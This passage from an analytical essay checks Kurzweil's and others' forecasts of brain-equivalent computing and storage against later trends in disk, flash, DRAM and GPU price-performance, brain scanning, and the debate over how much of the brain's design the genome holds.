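The forecast for 2020 was much less accurate. A terabyte cost about ten times as much as the more cautious version implied and nearly thirty times as much as the paper's own figure. In 2014, The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* noted that small drives held 500 to 667 gigabytes per platter and would need to hold 20 terabytes per platter within six years to meet the forecast. It concluded that this would not happen.

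Industry forecasters were slow to adjust. In the same year, a consortium of storage companies projected that density would grow by 30 per cent a year, reaching 10 terabits per square inch and allowing 100-terabyte drives by 2025, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014). Density had been growing at about a quarter of that rate. The largest drives in production in early 2026 held 44 terabytes, according to Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026). Seagate still plans to reach 100 terabytes.

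### Why growth slowed

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories, and disk prices rose. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* described thirty years of exponentially falling prices that a natural disaster had interrupted, at least for the time being. The chart of cost per byte in *Storage Media Update* (2020), on DSHR's Blog, seems at first to fit this account. The cost falls steeply, levels off after the floods, and then falls again much more slowly.

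The floods can explain the flat stretch, but not the slow decline that followed, because the factories recovered and the old rate did not return. The floods also came in late 2011, so they could not have caused a slowdown that began around 2010. The Register reported an analysis by David Rosenthal, the engineer who writes DSHR's Blog, in which disk storage in 2014 cost about seven times what it would have if the rate from before 2010 had continued.

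Growth slowed mainly because perpendicular recording was approaching its limit and its successor, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), was not ready. A 2008 Seagate road map showed HAMR taking over in about 2009, but DSHR's Blog (2013) noted that no company had shipped a HAMR drive by July 2013. Laboratories had demonstrated HAMR at over a terabit per square inch, but that was only about 30 per cent better than the best ordinary recording, a small gain given the difficulty of putting a reliable laser in every head. DSHR's Blog (2016) cited a market report suggesting that manufacturers would delay the new technologies further and extend the old ones to 20-terabyte drives by 2020.

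Seagate turned HAMR into a regular product in 2024, about fifteen years after the date on its road map. The delay matters beyond disks because Kurzweil's argument relies on a new technology taking over whenever an old one reaches its limit. A successor existed, and engineers understood its physics well, but it took so long to take over that growth in storage density fell from over 40 per cent a year to 8 per cent.

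HAMR may have restarted faster growth. According to DSHR's Blog (2025), it did not really begin to affect the industry until later in 2025. Going from 32 to 44 terabytes in about two years amounts to growth of 17 per cent a year. But in *Data Storage Trends*, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) still wrote that disk density growth had slowed in recent years. One product generation is too little to establish a new trend, and 17 per cent is far below the rate Kryder and Kim assumed.

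The fall in prices slowed somewhat less than the growth in density. In the past, density accounted for about three quarters of the fall in price per byte, according to *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), on DSHR's Blog. Lauhoff's rates imply that it accounted for only about half between 2012 and 2024. Part of the rest came from fitting more platters into each drive, which spreads the cost of the motor and casing over more bytes. The National Academies' *Current Data Storage Technologies* (2024) treats extra platters as only a partial remedy, and manufacturers can't keep adding them for long in a case of fixed height.

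By 2026 demand had become a problem too. Seagate had already allocated its production of large drives for the year, mostly to companies building data centres for AI. Tom's Hardware lists a 30-terabyte HAMR drive at $599.99, or $20 per terabyte, no cheaper than the average for 2024.

### How flash memory passed the disk

While disks slowed down, flash memory kept improving. Flash chips store bits as trapped electric charge. Lauhoff put their density in 2024 at about 18,000 billion bits per square inch, ten times that of disk, and found that it had grown 34 per cent a year since 2012. Manufacturers achieved this by stacking layers of memory cells on one chip, whereas a disk records on a single layer per surface.

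In 2005 Kryder expected tiny hard disks to replace flash cards and spread to phones and cameras, but, as The Register observed, the opposite happened. According to the 2009 news report on his later paper, flash would reach technical limits before 2020. That was reasonable for flat chips, whose cells could not shrink much further, but stacking cells removed the need to shrink them.

Kryder and Kim were right, however, that other technologies would struggle to compete with disks on price. In 2024 flash still cost $75 per terabyte, nearly five times as much as disk. Flash density had grown by 34 per cent a year, but its price fell by only 18 per cent a year because each added layer takes more work to manufacture. Density is therefore an unreliable guide to price, which the brain forecast depends on.

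### When $1,000 bought 10^13 bits

Kurzweil's 10^13 bits are 1.25 terabytes, so his forecast for 2018 works out to $800 per terabyte. Whether the forecast came true depends on the kind of memory.

- **Disk.** In 2007 Hitachi began selling the first one-terabyte drive for about $400. A single drive held 8 × 10^12 bits, and $1,000 bought two and a half times that. If the price had halved in the previous 18 months, disks met the target in 2005, the year Kurzweil's book appeared.
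- **Flash.** Lauhoff's figures imply a price of about $810 per terabyte in 2012, so flash met the target around then, some six years early.
- **Main memory.** This is the fast memory, usually a type called DRAM, that holds whatever a processor is working on. In 2018 it cost roughly $8 to $10 per gigabyte, so $1,000 bought 100 to 125 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits. That is a tenth of the target. In 2026 a gigabyte still cost several dollars at least, when the target requires 80 cents.

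Kurzweil based his date on the chip industry's road map and meant main memory, so his forecast failed by his own terms. Growth had begun to slow before he published. Rieber cites a textbook account that the capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled only every two years from 1998, and doubled once between 2006 and 2010. Even so, Google Research's *Moore's Law, Part 3* extrapolated in 2013 that a terabyte of memory would cost less than $100 by 2025.

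Disks met the target of 10^13 bits long ago, but the kinds of memory differ enormously in speed. The 30-terabyte drive that Tom's Hardware lists reads 275 megabytes per second, so reading 10^13 bits (1.25 terabytes) once takes an hour and a quarter, compared with about a second under Moravec's rule of thumb. A single disk would be useless for a program that needed all those bits to produce each reply, but it would work well for one that needed only a few facts at a time. The date when the target is met therefore depends on which kind of memory the software needs.

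### A cubic millimetre of cortex and of flash

Besides comparing prices, advocates of the hardware argument could ask whether chips already store more bits than brain tissue in the same space. The calculation is easy, but the answer depends on the assumptions behind it.

The chip holds 18,000 billion bits per square inch, or 2.8 × 10^10 bits per square millimetre. Manufacturers grind the silicon thin before packaging it, and if each chip is 0.05 millimetres thick, twenty fit in a millimetre, which gives 5.6 × 10^11 bits per cubic millimetre. A commonly used round figure for the cortex is a billion synapses per cubic millimetre. At 4.7 bits each, the value that anatomists inferred from synapse size in rats, that is 4.7 × 10^9 bits. On these assumptions, flash is about 120 times as dense as cortex.

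Changing the thickness of the chip or the number of synapses by a factor of two hardly affects the conclusion, but a different number of bits per synapse can reverse it. With the 10^4 bits per connection in Kurzweil's structural estimate, the same piece of cortex holds 10^13 bits and is 18 times as dense as the chip.

The comparison also favours the chip because it leaves out the controller, wiring, power supply and separate processor that the chip needs to work. The cubic millimetre of cortex includes wiring and a blood supply, and it processes information as well as storing it. Comparing a complete device with a complete organ is fairer. A 44-terabyte disk drive occupies about 390 cubic centimetres and stores 9 × 10^8 bits per cubic millimetre. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres with 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each stores 3 × 10^8 bits per cubic millimetre. The drive's storage density is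 still three times the brain's, compared with a factor of 120 between the chip and the cortex.

### What the bits cost and what they are for

At the prices Lauhoff gives for 2024, the main estimates of the brain's memory would cost the following amounts to store.

| Estimate | Terabytes | On disk | On flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 10^9 bits | 0.000125 | Less than 1 cent | About 1 cent |
| Kurzweil, functional, 10^13 bits | 1.25 | $20 | $94 |
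| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each | 59 | $940 | $4,400 |
| Reber, 2 × 10^16 bits | 2,500 | $40,000 | $190,000 |
| Kurzweil, structural, 10^18 bits | 125,000 | $2 million | $9.4 million |

The slowdown therefore matters only for the largest estimates. The disk space for any of the first three estimates cost less than $1,000 in 2024. For Kurzweil's structural estimate, the price would still have to fall by a factor of 2,000. That would take until about 2074 if the price fell by 14 per cent a year, or until about 2047 if bits per dollar grew by 40 per cent a year.

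These prices show which of the estimated amounts of storage are affordable, but not what a machine could do with that storage. In 2024, $940 bought enough disk space to record the strength of every synapse in a human brain, but nobody had measured those strengths.

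## Whether computing power per dollar kept growing as forecast

The argument's third premise also requires $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second by about 2020. This is harder to check than the price of storage, because forecasters used "Moore's law" for several trends at once. Kurzweil, in *Turing’s Prophecy*, defined it as a doubling of computing speed and density every 18 months, so that the same money buys twice the speed and twice the memory. He said it had held for more than a hundred years. Moore's own law cannot be that old, because it counts transistors on a chip, and engineers first built such chips around 1960. The 18-month rate also conflicts with another of Kurzweil's figures. Over a century, that rate would multiply performance by about 10^20, but in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he put the century's gain per dollar at a trillion, or 10^12.

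### Four trends under one name

Popular writing used the name "Moore's law" for growth in the number of transistors on a chip, clock speed (how many times per second a processor's timing signal ticks), the operations per second that a dollar buys, and the speed of the largest computers. Growth in all four has slowed.

| Trend | Earlier doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 2 years (1971–2000) | 2.9 years (2012–2022) |
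| Clock speed | 2.5 years (1990s to 2000–2006) | 29 years (2004–2023) |
| Operations per second per dollar | 1.1 years (1980–2006) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1.1 years (1993–2006) | 1.8 years (2011–2024) |

*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives the early transistor counts, 2,300 on a 1971 chip and 42 million on Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000. For the later period, the table uses Nvidia's largest graphics chips, which had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022. The other early rates come from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), in which the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. The recent figure for operations per dollar is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

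### Why clock speeds stalled

The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004 and at about 6 billion in 2023. Heat is the main reason for the stall. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, and its power consumption is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers make a transistor 30 per cent smaller in each direction. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value, its voltage can fall to 0.7 as well, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half as much power (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4) and takes up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before. For three decades this let manufacturers raise clock speeds with each generation.

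By about 2005, manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and speed up as before, each one uses the same power but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

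In the comments on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, readers argued about what the stall in clock speed meant for Kurzweil's forecast. One pointed out that newer processors outperformed the Pentium 4 by about as much as Moore's law would suggest, although some ran at half its clock speed. Another replied that existing programs run faster when clock speed rises, but programmers must rewrite them to benefit from parallel processors. The second point matters for many everyday programs but much less for simulating neurons or running neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel. The stall therefore did little to weaken the forecast about brains.

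### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil did not base his forecast on transistors alone. His law of accelerating returns has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so W doubles at a fixed interval. If the money and effort devoted to computing also grow exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth, and his date of 2025 for ordinary computers relies on it.

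His main evidence is a chart that begins with the equipment used for the 1890 American census. It then covers machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and finally integrated circuits, the only stage that Moore's law describes. In the 2009 interview he said that the world wars and the Great Depression had not visibly affected the curve. He inferred that the growth does not depend on any particular technology.

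The review the readers were commenting on accused Kurzweil of cherry-picking technologies that fit his law. Readers offered counterexamples, including nuclear power, drug discovery and aircraft, whose speed record dates from 1976. Kurzweil (2007) answered a similar charge about another of his charts, which plots milestones from the origin of life to the Internet. He said he had used 14 lists, each by a different thinker.

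Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had assembled those lists, criticized Kurzweil's use of them in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006). He wrote that he had supplied the dates for one list and that another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil had then added the average of 13 lists and counted it as a fifteenth source. This seriously weakens the claim that a general law governs both evolution and technology, but it does not affect the chart of computers.

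### What Nordhaus found

Nordhaus's study is an independent check on that chart. His unit of computing speed is that of a person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Early machines offered only a modest advantage. A 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs found that a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as one without. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

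Nordhaus then estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted price of computing power fell in each period. The table converts his rates into the time the price took to halve.

| Period | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear fall |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

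The last two rows support Kurzweil's claim that price-performance was doubling about once a year when he wrote. The rest of the table does not show steady acceleration: progress was slow until the Second World War, jumped, slowed for decades and jumped again in the mid-1980s. Between 1910 and 1950, Kurzweil's doubling time of three years would have made computing 10,000 times cheaper, while Nordhaus's rates imply that it became only about 12 times cheaper. Nordhaus warns that his data from before 1945 may contain large errors, but they would have to be enormous to close this gap. The choice of machines probably explains much of the gap, since Kurzweil plotted 49 and Nordhaus used several times as many.

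Nordhaus had to link different speed tests because modern benchmarks can't run on adding machines. To check whether errors had built up across these links, he had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by his index, which is good agreement for a comparison across a century and a half.

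### S-curves and successor technologies

Modis's broader objection was that real growth eventually slows as it approaches a ceiling, so that it traces an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic function:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The early part of the curve looks like an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that an exponential is only 15 per cent above the S-curve when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. A forecaster with noisy data could easily miss that difference, even though only about a sevenfold increase remains. Modis also doubted the double exponential. Kurzweil saw one only when he divided performance by price, and that ratio need not accelerate if both follow S-curves.

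Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but replied that when a technology nears its limit, the pressure to find a replacement produces the next one, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, which engineers could no longer shrink. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

Both sides misjudged the timing. Modis extrapolated from Intel's processors and expected transistors per microprocessor to rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level, but the count on Nvidia's largest graphics chips had already risen elevenfold by 2022. Growth that follows an S-curve eventually ends, but the early part of the curve gives little indication of when. Kurzweil told the museum's interviewer that scientists at Intel expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over before 2020. The processors on sale in 2026 still use silicon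 transistors. Manufacturers do stack memory chips, but most of the gain in computing has come from parallel processors and less precise arithmetic. Like heat-assisted disks, molecular circuits existed in the laboratory but were not ready when expected.

### A supercomputer with 10^16 operations per second

In an interview for Tom Peters' *Kurzweil, Ray*, Kurzweil said he expected a supercomputer to reach the brain's capacity by the end of the 2000s. In November 2011 the K computer, which Fujitsu built for the Japanese research institute RIKEN, performed 1.05 × 10^16 operations per second in the standard supercomputer test, so the forecast was off by less than two years.

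Extending the existing trend gave a good forecast in this case. Nordhaus found that the speed of the top machine grew by 87 per cent a year from 1993 to November 2006, when IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second. At that rate a machine would have reached 10^16 in mid-2012. Growth then slowed. By November 2024 the fastest ranked supercomputer, El Capitan in California, had reached 1.7 × 10^18, which implies growth of 48 per cent a year since the K computer.

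Companies have meanwhile built much larger installations for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the speed of the whole site is roughly 150,000 times Kurzweil's figure for a brain. But the speed of the largest machines depends on how much their owners spend, so it is poor evidence of what $1,000 buys.

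### The same capacity for $1,000

Kurzweil's 2005 chart of ordinary computers reached 10^16 in 2025, but his date of 2020 relied on special-purpose chips and borrowed Internet capacity. He later dropped those conditions. In his 2007 talk he expected conventional flat chips to reach 10^16 by about 2020, and in the 2009 interview he gave 2019, "even using conventional silicon".

Graphics cards are a good test because they offer far more operations per dollar than ordinary processors. Their speed depends on the precision of the numbers they process. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits, and notes that newer cards are often faster in less precise formats. Many neural networks still work well with parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values.

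The table compares two graphics cards, the RTX 3080 of 2020 ($699) and the RTX 5080 of 2025 ($999), using list prices and Nvidia's stated peak speeds.

| Precision | Operations per second for $1,000, 2020 | Operations per second for $1,000, 2025 | Shortfall from 10^16 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.3 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 180 times |
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 44 times |
| 4-bit | 6.8 × 10^14 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 11 times |

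Kurzweil's forecast failed at every precision for both 2020 and 2025. The size of the shortfall depends on the row. An 11-fold shortfall is about three and a half doublings, and a 180-fold shortfall is about seven and a half.

For lower estimates of the brain's capacity, whether $1,000 of hardware can match the brain depends on the numerical precision used. In 2020, $1,000 could buy Moravec's 10^14 in 16-bit operations, but even in 2025 it could not buy that many 32-bit operations. Carlsmith's 10^15 is nearly achievable for $1,000 with 4-bit numbers, but 32-bit performance is too low by a factor of 18. None of the three authors tied his estimate to a particular precision. The finding that synapses in rats have about 26 distinguishable sizes suggests that 4 or 5 bits may be enough to represent the strength of a connection, but adding up thousands of signals takes more bits.

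The comparison favors Kurzweil in one respect, because it leaves out the price of the other parts a graphics card needs to work. In Nordhaus's example from 2005, a $218 processor was part of an $809 computer. On the other hand, $1,000 in 2005 had the buying power of about $1,650 in 2025. Neither adjustment is large enough to change the result.

In the more than four years between the two cards, operations per dollar rose by only about a third in each row, or by about 60 per cent after inflation. Two cards are a small sample, and Nvidia had a strong incentive to reserve its best manufacturing capacity for data-centre chips, which sell for far more.

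### Growth since 2023

Epoch AI has the best recent figures for data-centre chips. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. It then divides by the price and weights the chips by how much buyers spent on them. Performance per 2025 dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025.

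This is growth of about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years that include one such jump are a short basis for a trend. But Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which also implies a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

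Part of the price is profit, so these figures understate what the technology alone could deliver. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, more than twice the average, but Epoch AI bases that figure on what Google pays to have the chip made. An outside buyer would probably pay more.

A doubling time of 1.7 years is respectable by historical standards and close to what Nordhaus found for the 1950s and 1960s. But the doubling time has lengthened, whereas the law of accelerating returns predicted that it would fall below a year and keep falling. If graphics cards improved at Epoch AI's rate from 2025, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2031 with 4-bit numbers, or about 2038 with 32-bit ones. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil's 2005 book forecast that $1,000 would buy ten times that much in the early 2030s.

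### Pearson's PlayStation

Ian Pearson, then head of futurology at the telecommunications company BT, compared the PlayStation 3 with the human brain in May 2005, just after Sony announced the console. He said it was 35 times as powerful as its predecessor and "one percent as powerful as a human brain", according to AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). The Kurzweil Library's *Digital Immortality* (2005) also reports his prediction that a PlayStation 5 would probably be as powerful as the brain.

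By Pearson's ratio, the PlayStation 5 had to be 100 times as powerful as the PlayStation 3 to match a human brain. Sony released it in November 2020 with a graphics processor rated at 10.3 trillion operations per second. How close it came depends on which figure Pearson meant for the PlayStation 3. Sony advertised 2 trillion operations per second for the whole PlayStation 3, which would make the PlayStation 5 about five times as powerful, or 5 per cent as powerful as a brain. The older console's main processor alone was rated at 218 billion, which would make the PlayStation 5 about 47 times as powerful, or 47 per cent as powerful as a brain.

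Pearson probably had the PlayStation 3's main processor in mind, because its rating was 35 times that of the PlayStation 2's. After that gain, the tenfold gain he needed in each of the next two generations must have looked cautious. Yet the PlayStation 5 reached less than half his target, even when its graphics processor is compared with the PlayStation 3's main processor. His implied figure for the brain was also low, at about 2 × 10^13 operations per second. A PlayStation 5 has 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity by Kurzweil's estimate.

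### Moravec's longer timetable

Moravec had expected affordable human-level hardware in the 2020s, but he later pushed his forecast back. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, quotes a 2009 article in which he said that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990. He put a home computer at 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain, and thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which would be between 2029 and 2039.

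Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that prices in 2015 were in line with Moravec's earlier graph. The graphics cards also suggest that Moravec did not need to change his mind. Grace used a formula from Sandberg and Bostrom to convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. By that conversion, $1,000 bought that much computing power in 2020, even with 32-bit numbers.

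Grace also questioned the $1,000 benchmark. A machine at that price, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, while the person it replaced might earn hundreds of times as much. Employers should be willing to pay up to about $1 million for such a machine, which would make the hardware affordable roughly a decade sooner.

Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, hardware with the capacity of a brain cost about $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate and $1,000 an hour by Kurzweil's. But nobody in 2015 could use $3 worth of computing to do an hour of general human work. Either Moravec's estimate was too low, or the hardware was already cheap enough and the software was missing.

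## Whether the software would follow: the plan to copy the brain

The argument's fourth premise was that software would catch up with hardware within about ten years. Kurzweil expected much of that software to come from scanning and modelling the brain. In his 2005 book, he forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, a date that has now arrived.

### Better scanners and a short genome

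Kurzweil compared the plan to taking apart an unfamiliar computer. An engineer who can only hold magnetic sensors near the case sees that the hard disk is busy whenever the machine updates a database, but learns little about how the machine works. With a probe on every circuit, the engineer can follow the signals and recover the design.

In 2005, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, showed details of one to three millimetres. This was too coarse to distinguish individual neurons, because a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of them. But by Kurzweil's figures, the resolution of such scanners, measured by volume, was doubling about every twelve months. He expected that in the 2020s robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record the activity of neurons from close by.

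He also argued that models follow soon after data. In his July 2006 talk, according to Chao and Aggarwal, he said that brain data were doubling every year, and he pointed to the University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum, which had 300,000 synapses. He thought such models would stay manageable because a region is often simpler to describe than the cells in it. For example, a model of how the pancreas regulates insulin is much less complicated than a single one of its insulin-producing cells.

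Finally, he argued that the brain's design can't be very large because the genome is small. The human genome fills about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that it would compress to 30 to 100 million. That is less than Microsoft Word's program file took up at the time.

The scanning trend did not continue. Twenty annual doublings would have shrunk the smallest volume a scanner could resolve from a one-millimetre cube to one about ten micrometres across, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body. The best research fMRI scanners of the mid-2020s resolve about 0.4 millimetres, which is only four doublings. No robots travel through capillaries. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of individual neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s.

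Microscopes that work on thin slices of dead tissue have done much better, and Kurzweil had mentioned this route too. He thought a resolution of 200 nanometres was approaching what full reverse engineering needs. The teams that now trace every connection in a piece of cortex use voxels of about 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, which produce more than 12,000 times as much data for the same volume as a resolution of 200 nanometres would.

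### Whether a copied brain would explain intelligence

McDermott (2006) challenged the plan in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, published in the field's leading journal, *Artificial Intelligence*. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, answered in the same journal a year later. Proulx (2007), summarizing Goertzel's article, lists three of McDermott's objections: Kurzweil had not proved that the singularity was coming, scanning a brain into a computer would not make anyone understand intelligence, and it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their own abilities without limit.

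The objection about understanding is weaker than it seems, because a sufficiently accurate copy of a brain would do what the original does whether or not anyone could explain it. Researchers could then pause the copy, duplicate it and change one part at a time, which they cannot do with a living person. In Kurzweil's plan, as Goertzel described it, researchers would use brain scans to build emulations, then study the emulations to develop machines that can improve themselves.

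But the objection does mean that Kurzweil cannot both use his lower hardware estimate and copy the brain without understanding it. That estimate, 10^16 operations per second, assumes simplified models of each region, and nobody can simplify a region without knowing what it does. A copy made without understanding would need something closer to his structural estimate of 10^19, and more if the chemistry matters.

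In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel (2007) found McDermott's arguments about self-improvement unconvincing. The two were partly arguing about a stronger claim than the forecast needs. To surpass the brain, machines only have to become somewhat better than people, and limits far above the human level would not stop them. Those limits matter for what Kurzweil expected afterwards. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a machine could surpass people and then progress slowly. Neither side had measurements of how the difficulty grows.

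Goertzel was an ally of Kurzweil's, but he thought Kurzweil had fleshed out one plausible scenario among several and should have attached confidence intervals to his dates. He also expected that general AI might arrive before brain emulation. He suggested putting learning programs into online virtual worlds, starting with talking parrots in the game Second Life, where thousands of human players would in effect teach them language. Little came of the parrots, but the idea that a program might learn from many people before anyone had copied a brain has held up better than Kurzweil's schedule for brain scanning.

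### Borrowing Moore's law for neuroscience

In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 report on the singularity, the science journalist John Horgan wrote that neuroscientists had not deciphered the neural code, the rules by which patterns of pulses represent what a person sees, remembers or intends. He argued that without the code, researchers would be unable to interpret even a vast number of recordings.

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to the way enthusiasts extended Moore's law to the cognitive sciences. The law held for so long partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on meeting it, and no industry was doing anything similar for the cognitive sciences. He compared this with medical chips that take many measurements from one drop of blood. They produce large amounts of data, but doctors already have more physiological information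 than they can use.

One of Nordmann's examples has since been tested. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute to a computer through a brain interface, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Optimists extrapolated that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. Nordmann called this extrapolation mindless, because reaching that speed would require knowing far more about how specific thoughts relate to physical processes in the brain.

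In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with implanted electrodes at 62 words per minute, a bit under half the speed of conversation. The optimists were therefore late and too confident. But Nordmann was wrong about what progress would require, because the team trained a program to match her brain signals to speech sounds without needing a theory of thought.

### What a short genome implies

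After Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, the press reported that he had promised a reverse-engineered brain by 2020. The angriest reply to his genome argument came from the biologist PZ Myers, who quoted the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. It starts with the genome's three billion base pairs, which are six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes, and compress to 50 million bytes. About half of that is taken to describe the brain, so 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code, should be enough to simulate it. Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed with the total.

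Myers replied that the design of the brain is not in the genome. The genome codes for molecular tools, and the brain develops as cells that contain those tools respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein. Its sequence is only 184 amino acids long, but biologists could learn what it does only from experiments on how it interacts with other proteins in a pathway that controls cell growth.

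Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain's design can contain before the brain interacts with its environment. He added that much of the brain is repetitive. The cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

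Myers (2010) disagreed in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, writing that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of the process it starts, just as the number of transistors in an Intel processor does not show how much information is in the games and office programs that run on it. Neurons of one type look alike but are each "as unique as a snowflake", and the genome does not specify those differences.

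Kurzweil was right on the narrow point about information. A process that follows fixed rules adds no information to what it started with, however intricate the result. The information in a brain beyond what the genome holds has to come from the rest of the fertilised egg, chance events during growth, and the senses. Myers's comparison supports this, because the games are not in the processor. Other people wrote them and loaded them later.

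His claim that compression could remove fifteen sixteenths of the genome is less well supported, because programs designed to compress DNA without loss remove only about a fifth. However, a different kind of evidence happens to give a similar number for what remains. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of the human genome, or around 65 million bytes.

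But a short program can be extremely hard to infer from its output. A few lines of code can print a trillion random-looking digits in an afternoon, but someone who has only the digits may never find the code. A scientist with brain scans is in that person's position. There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes. Scans and experiments rule out nearly all of them, but Kurzweil gave no estimate of how long it would take to rule out the rest.

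Biologists have the genetic recipe for a brain, but running it on a computer to avoid the search would take far more computing than simulating the finished brain at the level of its neurons. The recipe relies on the chemistry of living cells, so the computer would have to calculate how proteins fold, meet and react in billions of dividing cells over many months.

Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence and get a complete account of what the protein does. He was right, and nobody can do it in 2026 either. He also called predicting a protein's folded shape an essential first step that was still unsolved. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem at the end of 2020 by learning from known structures rather than calculating the chemistry.

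The neurologist Steven Novella took a position between the two, somewhat closer to Myers. SkepticBlog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* points out that there is no such thing as a brain that has not interacted with its environment. The visual cortex needs input from the eyes to organise itself properly, and the language areas need exposure to language. Repeated modules also differ from one another, because each has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

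Novella also distinguished problems that stay about equally hard throughout from those with diminishing returns. The last tenth of the genome project was about as hard as the first, so faster machines finished it early. In other fields each gain is harder to achieve than the last, and he gave speech recognition, Kurzweil's own speciality, as an example. But within about seven years, neural networks trained on large collections of speech were close to the accuracy of human transcribers, which suggests that when progress seems to stall, it may have stalled for only one method.

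The genome argument holds up only as a claim about what evolution had to supply. The inherited part of the brain's design is small compared with the 10^14 or more synapses of an adult, so most of their settings must come from growth, chance and learning. A fairly compact set of rules, given enough experience, can therefore produce human intelligence, at least when a cell carries them out. This counts against the fear that programmers would need trillions of lines of code. But it gives no basis for predicting when anyone will find the rules, and Kurzweil's forecast depended on such a date.

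### The complexity brake

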